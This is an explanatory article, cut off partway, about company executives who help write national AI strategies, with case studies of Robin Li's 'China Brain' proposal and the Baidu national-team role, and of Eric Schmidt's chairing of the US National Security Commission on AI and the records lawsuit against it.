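# Company executives as authors of national AI strategies and megaprojects

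## Who writes a national AI strategy, and how company leaders take part

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, funding and rules for a country's development of artificial intelligence (AI). Many observers regard Canada's 2017 strategy as the first, and China and Finland followed within the year. By the end of 2025 there were 95 published strategies and another 30 in preparation, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Governments issue these documents, but company leaders often help produce them. An executive author is a serving or recent company leader, or a technology investor, who proposes, drafts, chairs or directs a state AI plan. Some of these plans are policy papers, and others are megaprojects, which are single, centrally organised programmes costing billions, on the model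 of Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

### What a strategy contains

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out how it sees AI's role in the country and what it will fund first. *Missing Persons*, a paper from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, takes this working description from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Faveri and Bhasin sort the contents of a strategy into goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it plans to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect).

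They coded 74 strategies in this way and found that much of the content is standard. Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74, and ethical use of AI in 68. The strategies agree less on human rights goals, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports a similar pattern: 85% of the strategies it covers include ethical or responsible AI as an objective, but only 60% include developing a regulatory framework.

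Newer plans give more weight to compute, the specialised chips and data centres that firms use to train and run AI models. Who writes a plan therefore matters more commercially, because few companies can supply compute on a national scale, and a plan that calls for more of it creates customers for those companies.

### From idea to law

When a national AI strategy goes through every step, someone proposes an idea to the government, a commission or ministry studies it, officials consult the public and agree on a text, and parliament approves funding and passes laws. Many plans skip steps. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 began with an executive order in January that called for a plan within 180 days. The White House science office took public comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April. The plan came out on 23 July alongside three executive orders, without a commission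 or an act of Congress.

Many strategies stall at the later steps. An audit report published by the National Audit Office of Lithuania found that fewer than half of the countries examined reported a clearly defined AI budget. Japan, South Korea and Italy did each pass a national AI law in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. The index treats a published strategy as a sign of intent and cautions against reading it as progress. An executive who writes a strategy may therefore change very little, and others who had no part in writing it may still benefit from the budget.

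### Five roles, and how they differ from lobbying

Company leaders take part in five main ways:

- A proposer brings the state an idea that it has not yet adopted. Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, did this with his "China Brain" project in 2015.
- A commission member or chair helps to run the body that advises the government. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the US National Security Commission on AI.
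- An office-holder takes a government post. The venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026.
- A drafter writes the words. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly did so for the White House AI accord of September 2026.
- A builder runs a company that the state pays or favours under the plan. Jensen Huang's Nvidia, which designs AI chips, announced in October 2025 that it would create seven supercomputers for the US Department of Energy.

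One person can hold several of these roles at once or in turn. Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a hostile but detailed profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, counts one scientist and twelve technology executives and investors on the council. Huang is one of the twelve, so the head of a firm that builds for the government also advises it on science policy.

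A lobbyist tries to persuade the people who write a national AI strategy, while an executive author writes it, chairs the meeting or signs the contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI action plan raises concerns over people's rights amid regulatory rollback* cites a finding by the nonprofit Issue One that eight of the largest tech companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025 by the time of Issue One's report. Meta accounted for $13.8 million of that, with 86 lobbyists. These figures are available because US law requires lobbyists to report their work. The same law exempts what people say as members of a federal advisory committee, so an executive who moves from lobbying a committee to sitting on it drops out of the lobbying record.

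If a company submits a comment and similar wording later appears in a plan, the company may have influenced the text, or the officials may have already held the same view. The similarity is a reason to suspect the company's involvement, but it doesn't prove authorship.

### Capture, and the case for expertise

Critics often call the result regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) breaks this definition into two conditions: the outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. A bad plan that no company influenced is therefore not capture, and neither is a plan that an executive wrote entirely but that served the public well.

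The best-known version of the theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep rivals out. Later scholars added the reverse case, in which firms keep the rules weak. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, most of whom work for companies with a stake in the outcome.

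The extent of company influence is harder to establish. The co-directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that "Big Tech interests" wrote the US AI Action Plan, but this is more a charge about whose interests prevailed than evidence of who drafted the text. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach. They examined 100 news articles about four events (the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France) and found 249 instances of 27 known patterns of corporate capture. The most common were stock narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but it depends on what journalists chose to report, and the use of a tactic doesn't prove that the policy came out worse.

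The opposing argument is that a state without frontier expertise plans badly. Companies make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Investors put $285.9 billion into private US AI in 2025 alone, by Stanford HAI's count, while federal AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Most universities lack the computing power to study frontier models. A ministry that needs to know how many chips a national data centre requires, or which safety tests are feasible, will find few people outside the industry who have done the work. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable".

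*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulatory capture need not involve corruption, and that many groups besides tech firms might attempt it. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, and any of them could influence a central AI regulator to protect itself, so excluding company executives would not make the process neutral.

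This argument supports listening to executives more than it supports letting them write the strategy. A government can take a company's evidence, hire its own engineers and draft the strategy itself. This is difficult when nobody on its staff can check what the company says. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited their firm.

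### What 17 policy experts said

The Wei study is the closest look at how this influence works in practice. Wei interviewed AI policy experts for 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, and the team coded the transcripts. Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and researchers, and the rest with civil society, six in the US, three in the EU and one in Britain. The team did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Wei showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

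| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Framing which problems and options officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power that steer university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selecting what officials learn |
| Status | 7 | Deference to technical experts and prominent executives |
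| Media capture | 7 | Influence on policy by way of the press |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Political money, speaking invitations, other favours |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can assess |

The experts disagreed about the revolving door between government and industry, which some thought a minor issue until AI rules were in force. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's worry that firms would use rules against competitors. Most did not think US policy at the time reflected regulatory capture.

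Two of the channels, agenda-setting and status, fit executive authors particularly well. A proposer's job is to set the agenda, and the experts' examples of agenda-setting included the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also included voluntary commitments, which are company promises that no law enforces, because these can become the template for later regulation. Status helps explain why governments pick famous executives for commissions. One EU think-tank employee said that officials want to be near "the cool tech CEO".

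The study has a small sample and leaves out the companies' own account. Its numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The interviews also took place before the US plans of 2025 and 2026, so the finding that capture had not yet happened is out of date.

### Whom governments consult

Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses who testified on AI in the US Congress in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry supplied 37% of them, more than any other group, and academia supplied 15%.

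In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial written comments on 40 US regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of them, more than any other group. But for comments of equal length, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses. There is no sign in these comments that companies are trying to swamp regulators with technical evidence. Companies may put less effort into comments because they have better ways to influence policy. Tran and colleagues point to lobbying, testimony and the media, where industry has a large advantage.

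Taking part in a consultation also doesn't guarantee influence over the result. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the letters about the US AI Action Plan with the topics in the plan itself. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while the plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. This overlap could mean that industry captured the process, but it could equally mean that the administration already agreed with industry. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied earlier consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which drew 510, 73 and 326 responses. Individuals made up 74% of the American respondents and firms only 9%, but Aaronson and Moreno did not find officials responsive to the comments in any of the three countries.

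Companies also differ in what they want. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the Action Plan submissions closely and classified the rest with a language model. They found broad support among companies for light regulation, but the large AI laboratories and internet platforms pressed for speed, while older enterprise-technology firms stressed responsible use. Advocacy for safety was largely absent, with the AI company Anthropic a notable exception. When a government picks an executive to write its plan, it is therefore also choosing among quite different views of the risks.

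### Safeguards

The main US safeguard for commissions is the Federal Advisory Committee Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, Congress passed it in 1972 because it believed some committees were duplicative, inefficient and poorly supervised. A committee under the Act must give notice of its meetings, open them to the public unless an exception applies, and generally make its records available. It must also file a charter that defines its mission and have a membership balanced in "the points of view represented", according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, also from the Service. The charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it. The balance rule appears to be loose, since the president's science council has only one scientist.

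The Act also has gaps. It does not cover a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), a rule from GSA, the agency that oversees the system. It does not cover a lone adviser, or a chief executive who simply sends the president a proposal. Its protection lasts only as long as the committee. In *Federal Advisory Committees*, published by the government watchdog POGO, former members of an open-government committee describe how its termination ended their work on a national action plan.

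Conflict-of-interest law covers individuals. A conflict of interest is a private stake that could sway someone's public judgement, whether or not it does. A US criminal statute bars executive-branch employees, including part-time "special government employees", from working on particular matters that affect their own finances. The official who appointed them can waive the ban in writing after finding that the stake is too small to compromise their service. The test is looser for advisory committee members, who can get a waiver if the need for them outweighs the potential conflict, so an executive's expertise can justify one.

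Public registers of interests let outsiders see a policymaker's stake but don't remove it. Senior US officials file public financial disclosures, while many part-time advisers file confidential ones. British ministers and members of parliament declare their interests in published registers. According to the Revolving Door Project, Sacks's disclosure stated that he and his firm had sold over $200 million in crypto holdings, but it still showed at least 449 AI investments.

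### Six questions for each case

Six questions help to separate documented authorship from influence that observers only infer.

1. Who had the idea and wrote the words? Drafts, minutes and named authors are documentation. Similar phrasing alone supports an inference.
2. What did the author's company stand to gain? Contracts and subsidies count, and so do lighter rules and cheaper electricity. A stake that never paid off still matters, because it could have swayed the advice.
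3. What is in the text on safety? Nearly every strategy mentions ethics, so the things to look for are a legal duty, a body to enforce it and money for that body.
4. Who received the money and control? The concern is concentration, in which a few companies or officials control compute, models, contracts or decisions.
5. What could the public see or contest? Public accountability means that people can find out how officials reached a decision, challenge it and get it changed.
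6. Would the state have done the same anyway? This is the hardest to answer. Since 71 of 74 strategies support AI research, an executive's call for research money reveals little about the executive's influence. A clause that is missing from the government's earlier drafts and from other countries' plans, and that happens to suit the author's company, is much better evidence.

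## Baidu and China Brain, 2015 to 2017

Robin Li (Li Yanhong), Baidu's founder and chief executive, made his "China Brain" proposal for a national AI programme in March 2015. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It is tempting to treat Li as the plan's author. The record supports something weaker: he asked early and in detail, and Baidu did well from what followed, but the most distinctive content of the 2017 plan came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. (A later Chinese neuroscience programme, which also goes by the name China Brain Project in English, is a separate effort.)

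### What a political adviser can do

Li made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body of more than 2,000 people from business, science, culture, the Communist Party and other groups. It meets in Beijing each March alongside the legislature, the National People's Congress. Science and Technology Daily (2014) repeated the official position that the Congress holds supreme state power, while the CPPCC exists for consultation, "democratic supervision" and the discussion of state affairs.

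A CPPCC member can submit a written proposal, which the conference's staff pass to the relevant ministry for a reply. The member can't vote on laws or budgets, and the ministry can reply without acting on the proposal. The seat is valuable to a company founder because it brings a hearing from officials and press coverage at the time of year when the government announces its priorities.

The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that Li also used the seat in 2015 to propose that hospitals open their appointment systems to commercial companies, which many cities did not allow. The change would have directly opened a market to internet firms. China Brain was a much larger proposal, and its benefit to Baidu was less obvious.

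### What Li asked for

The fullest account, Zhou's (2015) *李彦宏吁设“中国大脑”计划 推动人工智能发展*, is in Chinese and covers the speech Li gave in the Great Hall of the People on 9 March. Li began by arguing that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project had sped up innovation, advanced American high-tech industry and given the United States a lasting industrial lead. He said China should do the same with AI, which he described as a basic technology whose benefits spill over into medicine, manufacturing, transport and defence.

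He also pointed to what other governments were already doing. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had supported military, intelligence and medical uses of AI since 2010 through grants and technical contests. The European Union had chosen its Human Brain Project as a flagship in January 2013, with 112 organisations from 24 countries and an expected cost of €1.19 billion. Li thought that China was only slightly behind developed countries in AI, and that a national plan therefore offered a chance to "overtake on the bend", a common Chinese phrase for passing a rival while the technology is changing.

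Li wanted the state to provide dedicated funds and lead the programme, which would concentrate on these fields:

- human-machine interaction, including speech recognition, image recognition and the understanding of meaning
- self-driving vehicles, in particular how they perceive complex surroundings and make decisions
- big-data prediction for the economy, national security, markets and public health
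- medical diagnosis, drones, and robots for military and civilian use

Li's more unusual proposal was to run the research as "horse racing", a market mechanism in which many parties take part and results decide the winners. He said Chinese research funding worked instead by "judging horses", with officials picking the candidates they thought would win. The competitors would share the world's largest public AI platform, with perhaps several hundred thousand servers, where they could use data, test models and build applications. Li was asking for what this report calls a national compute resource, years before most governments considered one.

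Li also wanted the army involved. Perez reported in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans* that Li told journalists the military was welcome to join because it had plenty of money, had helped drive innovation before and badly wanted new technology. In his speech, he listed unmanned combat equipment among the benefits.

Zhou's account contains no budget, timetable or targets. It also contains nothing on safety, ethics, privacy, law or jobs.

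### Baidu's stake

Baidu was already working in most of the fields that Li wanted the state to fund. According to *Founder Puts Research at Heart of His Company*, a 2015 profile on the website of China's patent office, CNIPA, the company had filed more than 500 AI patent applications worldwide and spent 6.99 billion yuan on research and development in 2014, about 14% of its revenue. In 2014 it also hired the AI researcher Andrew Ng to run its research, which included two Beijing laboratories and a new one in Silicon Valley. MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu planned to spend $300 million on the Silicon Valley laboratory and an adjoining development office over five years.

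Li had a conflict of interest, though not a hidden one, since he spoke in public and everyone knew he ran Baidu. An open competition would have suited Baidu, which already had the engineers and the data to win it. But his position also made his advice worth hearing. Baidu had invested seriously in AI since about 2012, so Li had seen what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) could do with images and speech before most officials had reason to care. He was right that AI would matter across the whole economy.

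### What the state did next

The State Council issued its Internet Plus guidelines in July 2015, four months after Li's speech. The guidelines mainly aimed to connect traditional industries to the internet. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), a review of early Chinese AI policy, notes that they also covered the use of AI in new services and support for leading AI firms. AI was one of many items in the guidelines, which fell far short of a national AI programme.

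In May 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, and three other agencies followed with a three-year Internet Plus AI plan, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*. One of its nine projects matches Li's platform more closely than anything else in Chinese policy of the time. For this project, the agencies promised shared computing clusters for deep learning and open libraries of text, speech, images, video and maps for training models, to lower the cost of AI innovation. They didn't specify the number of servers. They also promised regular contact between officials, AI experts and leading firms, which gave companies a standing channel that didn't depend on a CPPCC seat.

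The state funding that can be traced was modest. Yujia He (2017), in *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future*, found 1.05 billion yuan (about $152 million) for Internet Plus infrastructure in the 2017 central budget. Baidu had spent more than six times that on research in 2014. Other programmes also paid for AI, and Yujia He warns that direct funding was difficult to quantify, but her figures include nothing on the scale of the Apollo programme.

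Baidu got its first formal role in February 2017. China Daily's *Baidu to lead national AI effort* reported that the NDRC had appointed the company to lead a national laboratory for deep-learning technologies and applications, with Tsinghua University and Beihang University among its partners. Li had asked the state to build a platform that companies could use. Under this arrangement, Baidu instead shared its own computing power, algorithms and data, and gained a central official position in the field in return.

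Weeks later, Li returned to the CPPCC and asked for preferential policies for AI, a national facial-recognition system to find missing children, and traffic lights that adapt to congestion (He Wei, 2017, *Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li*). At the same sessions, AI appeared in the premier's annual work report for the first time, and the science minister, Wan Gang, announced that a national AI plan was coming.

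### Proposal and plan side by side

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) allows a point-by-point comparison of the plan with Li's proposal.

| Subject | Li, March 2015 | State Council, July 2017 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech, images, language | Priority field | Priority field | Match |
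| Self-driving | Cars | Cars, ships, rail, aircraft | Match, wider |
| Medicine, drones, robots | Priority fields | Priority fields | Match |
| Military | Invited to join and pay | Two-way sharing of technology with civilian firms and universities | Match, more formal |
| Shared computing | One platform, several hundred thousand servers | Many platforms and supercomputing centres, no server count | Diluted |
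| Choice of winners | Open "horse race" | Market-led, with "backbone" firms in leading roles | Partly dropped |
| Form | One flagship on the model of Apollo | One AI megaproject plus many existing programmes | Mostly dropped |
| Basic theory | Little | Eight fields, from machine learning to quantum computing | Added |
| Policing, courts, social control | Little | Extensive | Added |
| Targets | None | 2020, 2025 and 2030 | Added |
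| Safety, ethics, law, jobs | None | A section of the plan | Added |

The items the state added and dropped are more informative than the matching rows, because almost any AI plan of that period would have included speech recognition, robots and self-driving cars.

The targets called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and lead overall by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when related industries were to be worth more than 10 trillion. A market research firm had estimated China's whole AI industry at 9.56 billion yuan in 2016. The definitions may not be comparable, but if they are, the 2020 target required the industry to grow about sixteenfold in four years.

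The plan's safety content goes further than that of most AI strategies of the time. The State Council promised research on civil and criminal liability for AI, a system for tracing decisions and holding people to account, and supervision of the design and use of AI systems. It aimed for initial ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and for initial laws and an ability to assess AI security by 2025. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017) called this recognition of the need for rules unusually foresighted. But the plan gave the safety work no separate budget, and the office responsible for carrying out the plan was in the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose job was to promote the technology. Binding rules came later, mostly from the internet regulator, which brought in measures on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023.

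In the plan, "controllable" AI also means AI that helps the state control society. The State Council wanted systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to maintain social stability. Elsa Kania, one of Creemers's co-authors, noted that facial recognition was already being used to track down criminals and dissidents. Li's list included national security, but the emphasis on monitoring the public came from the state.

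Creemers's main criticism was that the plan was not a moonshot like Apollo, which had one clear objective. He thought it read like a wish list, with some phrases included only to placate rival agencies. Li's proposal was more focused.

### Who shaped the plan

Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, had been writing about "AI 2.0" since 2016. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, his introduction to a journal issue on the subject, used "next-generation AI" and "AI 2.0" interchangeably. The Academy ran a major consulting project on AI 2.0 in China, and Pan published a book on the results. The publisher's description of the book lists the technologies behind AI 2.0: big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, collective intelligence, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous unmanned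 systems.

The 2017 plan lists the same five in both its research goals for 2020 and its programme of basic theory. DigiChina's translators wrote "swarm" where the book has "collective". Only big data and unmanned vehicles appear in Li's proposal. The government's science plan for 2016 to 2020 had already made "artificial intelligence 2.0" a priority, and in November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology put Pan in charge of the committee that advises on the 2017 plan. Li's case lacks this kind of evidence, in which an unusual set of terms appears in one group's papers and then in the government's text.

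Creemers and colleagues thought the ministry itself drove the plan, because it was losing influence and could regain it by linking AI to nearly every other science programme. That need not conflict with the Academy's role, since ministries commonly take their technical content from academies. Companies also had some part. Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, describe themselves as experts from academia and industry who were involved in various stages of the plan. But the published plan names no drafters, so outsiders can't tell which company contributed what.

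AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, is the most popular explanation. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the plan came out. The New York Times, as cited by Quartz, reported that two unnamed professors who had advised the government said these defeats played a role in its ambitions. *人工智能驱动的中国经济数字化转型* (2018), a study by Tsinghua University's Center for Internet Development and Governance in cooperation with Baidu, used Baidu search data from 2014 to 2017 and found that the first match set off a rapid rise in Chinese interest in AI. These data show a change in public attention. AlphaGo probably raised the level of ambition, but it can't explain the AI content of Internet Plus, which came eight months before the first match.

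The State Council also justified its plan by pointing out that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security. The Obama White House had published a report and a research plan on AI in October 2016. Li had made the same argument in 2015 with different examples, but Chinese officials did not need him to learn about US policy.

Li's influence is most plausible in the early stages. His call came before AlphaGo, the American papers and the AI 2.0 project's results. The shared computing clusters in the 2016 plan resemble the platform he proposed closely enough to suggest a link, though no document confirms one. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, also called at the 2016 sessions for AI to become a national strategy. The state had been moving this way for a decade, since a 2006 science plan listed smart sensors and robots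 among its frontier technologies. China would very likely have had a national AI plan by about 2017 even without Li.

### The national team

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to a "national team" and assigned each to lead an open platform, a set of tools that other firms could build on. Baidu was to lead the platform for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The ministry later added more companies, starting with SenseTime in 2018.

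Officials picked one company per field and announced the choice in advance, which was close to the opposite of the race that Li had proposed. In the ministry's defence, all four companies were already strong in the fields they received, so it was perhaps recognising the winners of competition that had already taken place in the market. New America's analysts took roughly this view. They wrote that none of the four platforms was new, and that the government was benefiting from a surge of private investment for which it seemed keen to take credit. Baidu had already launched its self-driving platform, Apollo, and planned to add $1.5 billion to its research spending on it over three years.

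The title brought Baidu status and influence more than money. Its AI chief, Wang Haifeng, became one of five company members on Pan's 27-member advisory committee. Another was Yu Kai, the founder of the chip firm Horizon Robotics and a former head of Baidu's deep-learning laboratory. But Baidu had none of the 14 AI projects that the NDRC chose to support in 2018. The list included Alibaba's cloud business, iFlytek, the drone maker DJI and the ride-hailing company Didi. Alibaba and Tencent had also joined the national team without proposing a China Brain. The state seems to have rewarded companies for their size and technical strength, and Li's proposal may have added little to what Baidu would have received anyway.

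### Li's later proposals

Over the next few years Li's requests became narrower and closer to his products. In 2019 he submitted three proposals, on AI ethics, smart transport and electronic medical records. According to Zhang (2019) in *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions*, he wanted the government to bring together experts from several disciplines, AI companies, users and the public to research and design an ethics framework. The idea was sensible and included a wider range of participants than most, but it came two years after the state had put ethics into its own plan. He also said that people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that point and never would. AI had already surpassed the best human players at Go, so he presumably meant intelligence in general. If he is wrong, a framework built on that assumption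 would leave out the most serious risk.

In 2021 Li called for faster commercialisation of self-driving cars, arguing in part that they would cut carbon emissions (China Daily, *Baidu's Li makes a case for using emerging tech to sustain innovation*, 2021). In 2022 he asked for cities to allow driverless cars without a safety supervisor and for the road traffic safety law to be revised (China Daily, *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs*, 2022). Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service needed these permissions. By late 2025 it was running in about 22 cities.

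The state also punished some of the technology companies it worked with. Regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anti-competitive conduct in April 2021, and fined Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data in 2022. Alibaba was on the national team, and both Alibaba and Didi had projects on the NDRC's 2018 list. Regulatory capture is harder to achieve in China because the state kept the power to punish the companies that helped shape its plans, and used it on some of the largest.

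Li has since made his case in signed articles for state media. In *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展*, he welcomed the first mention of large AI models in the government's work report of March 2025 and argued that driverless cars had to get beyond regional trials. He also wrote a People's Daily commentary supporting "AI Plus", the State Council's current initiative to put AI to use across the economy and public services. He wrote that Baidu had "the responsibility, the capability and the confidence to lead this transformation" (quoted in Jiang, *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver*). Shared computing is also a state concern again. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026–30 five-year plan thinks the state can directly improve coordination of the country's computing infrastructure but can do little to speed up progress on advanced chips, which is an engineering problem.

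Li's view of American megaprojects has also changed. He told Campbell (2026), in the interview *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, that the American mainstream treats AI like a Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else, while China cares more about applications in its factories and products. He doubted that a single model could be better than everyone at everything. He also thought that rules should follow about half a step behind the technology, because regulators were unlikely to understand it better than its developers.

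In 2015 Li held up the Manhattan Project as a model for China. The contrast he now draws also oversimplifies the 2017 plan, in which the State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of AI technology. Baidu's own position may be part of the explanation. Li told Campbell that the company probably could not match what Google and OpenAI invest in training models, and that Chinese AI chips were two or three generations behind American ones. A strategy built on applications suits Baidu now, as a state-funded platform of several hundred thousand servers would have suited it in 2015.

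## Eric Schmidt and the US National Security Commission on AI

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created to advise it on AI. Robin Li, by contrast, proposed his AI programme to the Chinese state from a position with no power over the decision. The NSCAI began meeting in March 2019 and closed in October 2021. Its 15 named commissioners agreed on the final report by consensus, so the report's authorship is documented. It is harder to say what their companies and investments stood to gain, and how far their advice changed what Congress did.

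### How Congress chose the members

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The president signed the act on 13 August 2018. Congress told the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security and defence needs, and gave it nine subjects to review, including the ethics of military AI. The commission could only make recommendations. Congress first set it to close in October 2020 and later extended it by a year.

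The secretaries of defence and commerce appointed some of the commission's members, and the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees appointed the rest. A ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so both parties chose some of the commissioners. Inside Defense reported that Senator Mark Warner first nominated a fellow senator, then withdrew the nomination and picked Chris Darby, who ran the CIA-backed investment fund In-Q-Tel.

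Five of the 15 members had led or were leading parts of large technology companies:

- Schmidt, former chief executive of Google and former executive chairman of its parent, Alphabet
- Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle
- Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services
- Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs
- Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud

All four companies sell cloud computing, renting out servers and software. Winters (2022), a lawyer at the privacy group that sued the commission, points out in the critique *Playing Both Sides* that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts. Any plan for the Pentagon to buy more AI and cloud services would enlarge a market in which these companies were already bidding.

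The other members included Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who served as vice chair, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie, two heads of research groups, a university president and a former communications regulator. None represented a privacy or civil-liberties group. The case for including company members was that they had already adopted AI, as the government was trying to do. Schmidt and Work later wrote that the commission's business leaders were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI.

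### The fight over records and meetings

The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 and received more than 100 briefings. It gave no public notice of any meeting and opened none to the public.

In February 2019, before the commission's first meeting, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Pentagon for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. In September it asked the commission directly. EPIC received nothing from either, and on 27 September it sued the commission, Schmidt and the Pentagon in federal court in Washington.

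Judge Trevor McFadden first refused to order an immediate release, because EPIC had not shown that waiting would do irreparable harm. The case then concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request existing documents from a federal agency, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings. The government argued that the commission was not an "agency", but McFadden ruled on 3 December 2019 that it was. Congress had made it an independent establishment in the executive branch, which the records law covers. The defence act that created the commission exempted another body from that law but not the commission. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes McFadden comparing the government's plea not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child".

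The government then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so the open-meetings law did not apply. McFadden also rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He held that the two laws complement each other, since one opens past documents and the other opens future meetings. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, hold them in public and make its records available as it went along. The parties settled the remaining dispute in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

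The commission gave EPIC 14 batches of records between January 2020 and February 2021. The records contained working-group papers, emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt, and an exchange about a footnote that sharply criticised the EU's data protection law, with the correspondents' names blacked out. One outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and claimed that cutting the time to hire "is as important as making good decisions". An internal paper on Chinese surveillance called its consequences "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. These papers show what the commissioners received, but not that anyone agreed with it.

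The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report names transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles. It lists five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released under the records law, and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, but it does not mention the lawsuit. The commission had already sent Congress an initial report and an interim report before the first release of records in January 2020. The public could therefore comment on the final recommendations but not on the choices that had framed them.

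### The case about China and the price

The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021. The American Institute of Physics put its length at 750 pages. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself against AI or to compete in it. They considered China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They also took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade, which the State Council had set out in its 2017 plan.

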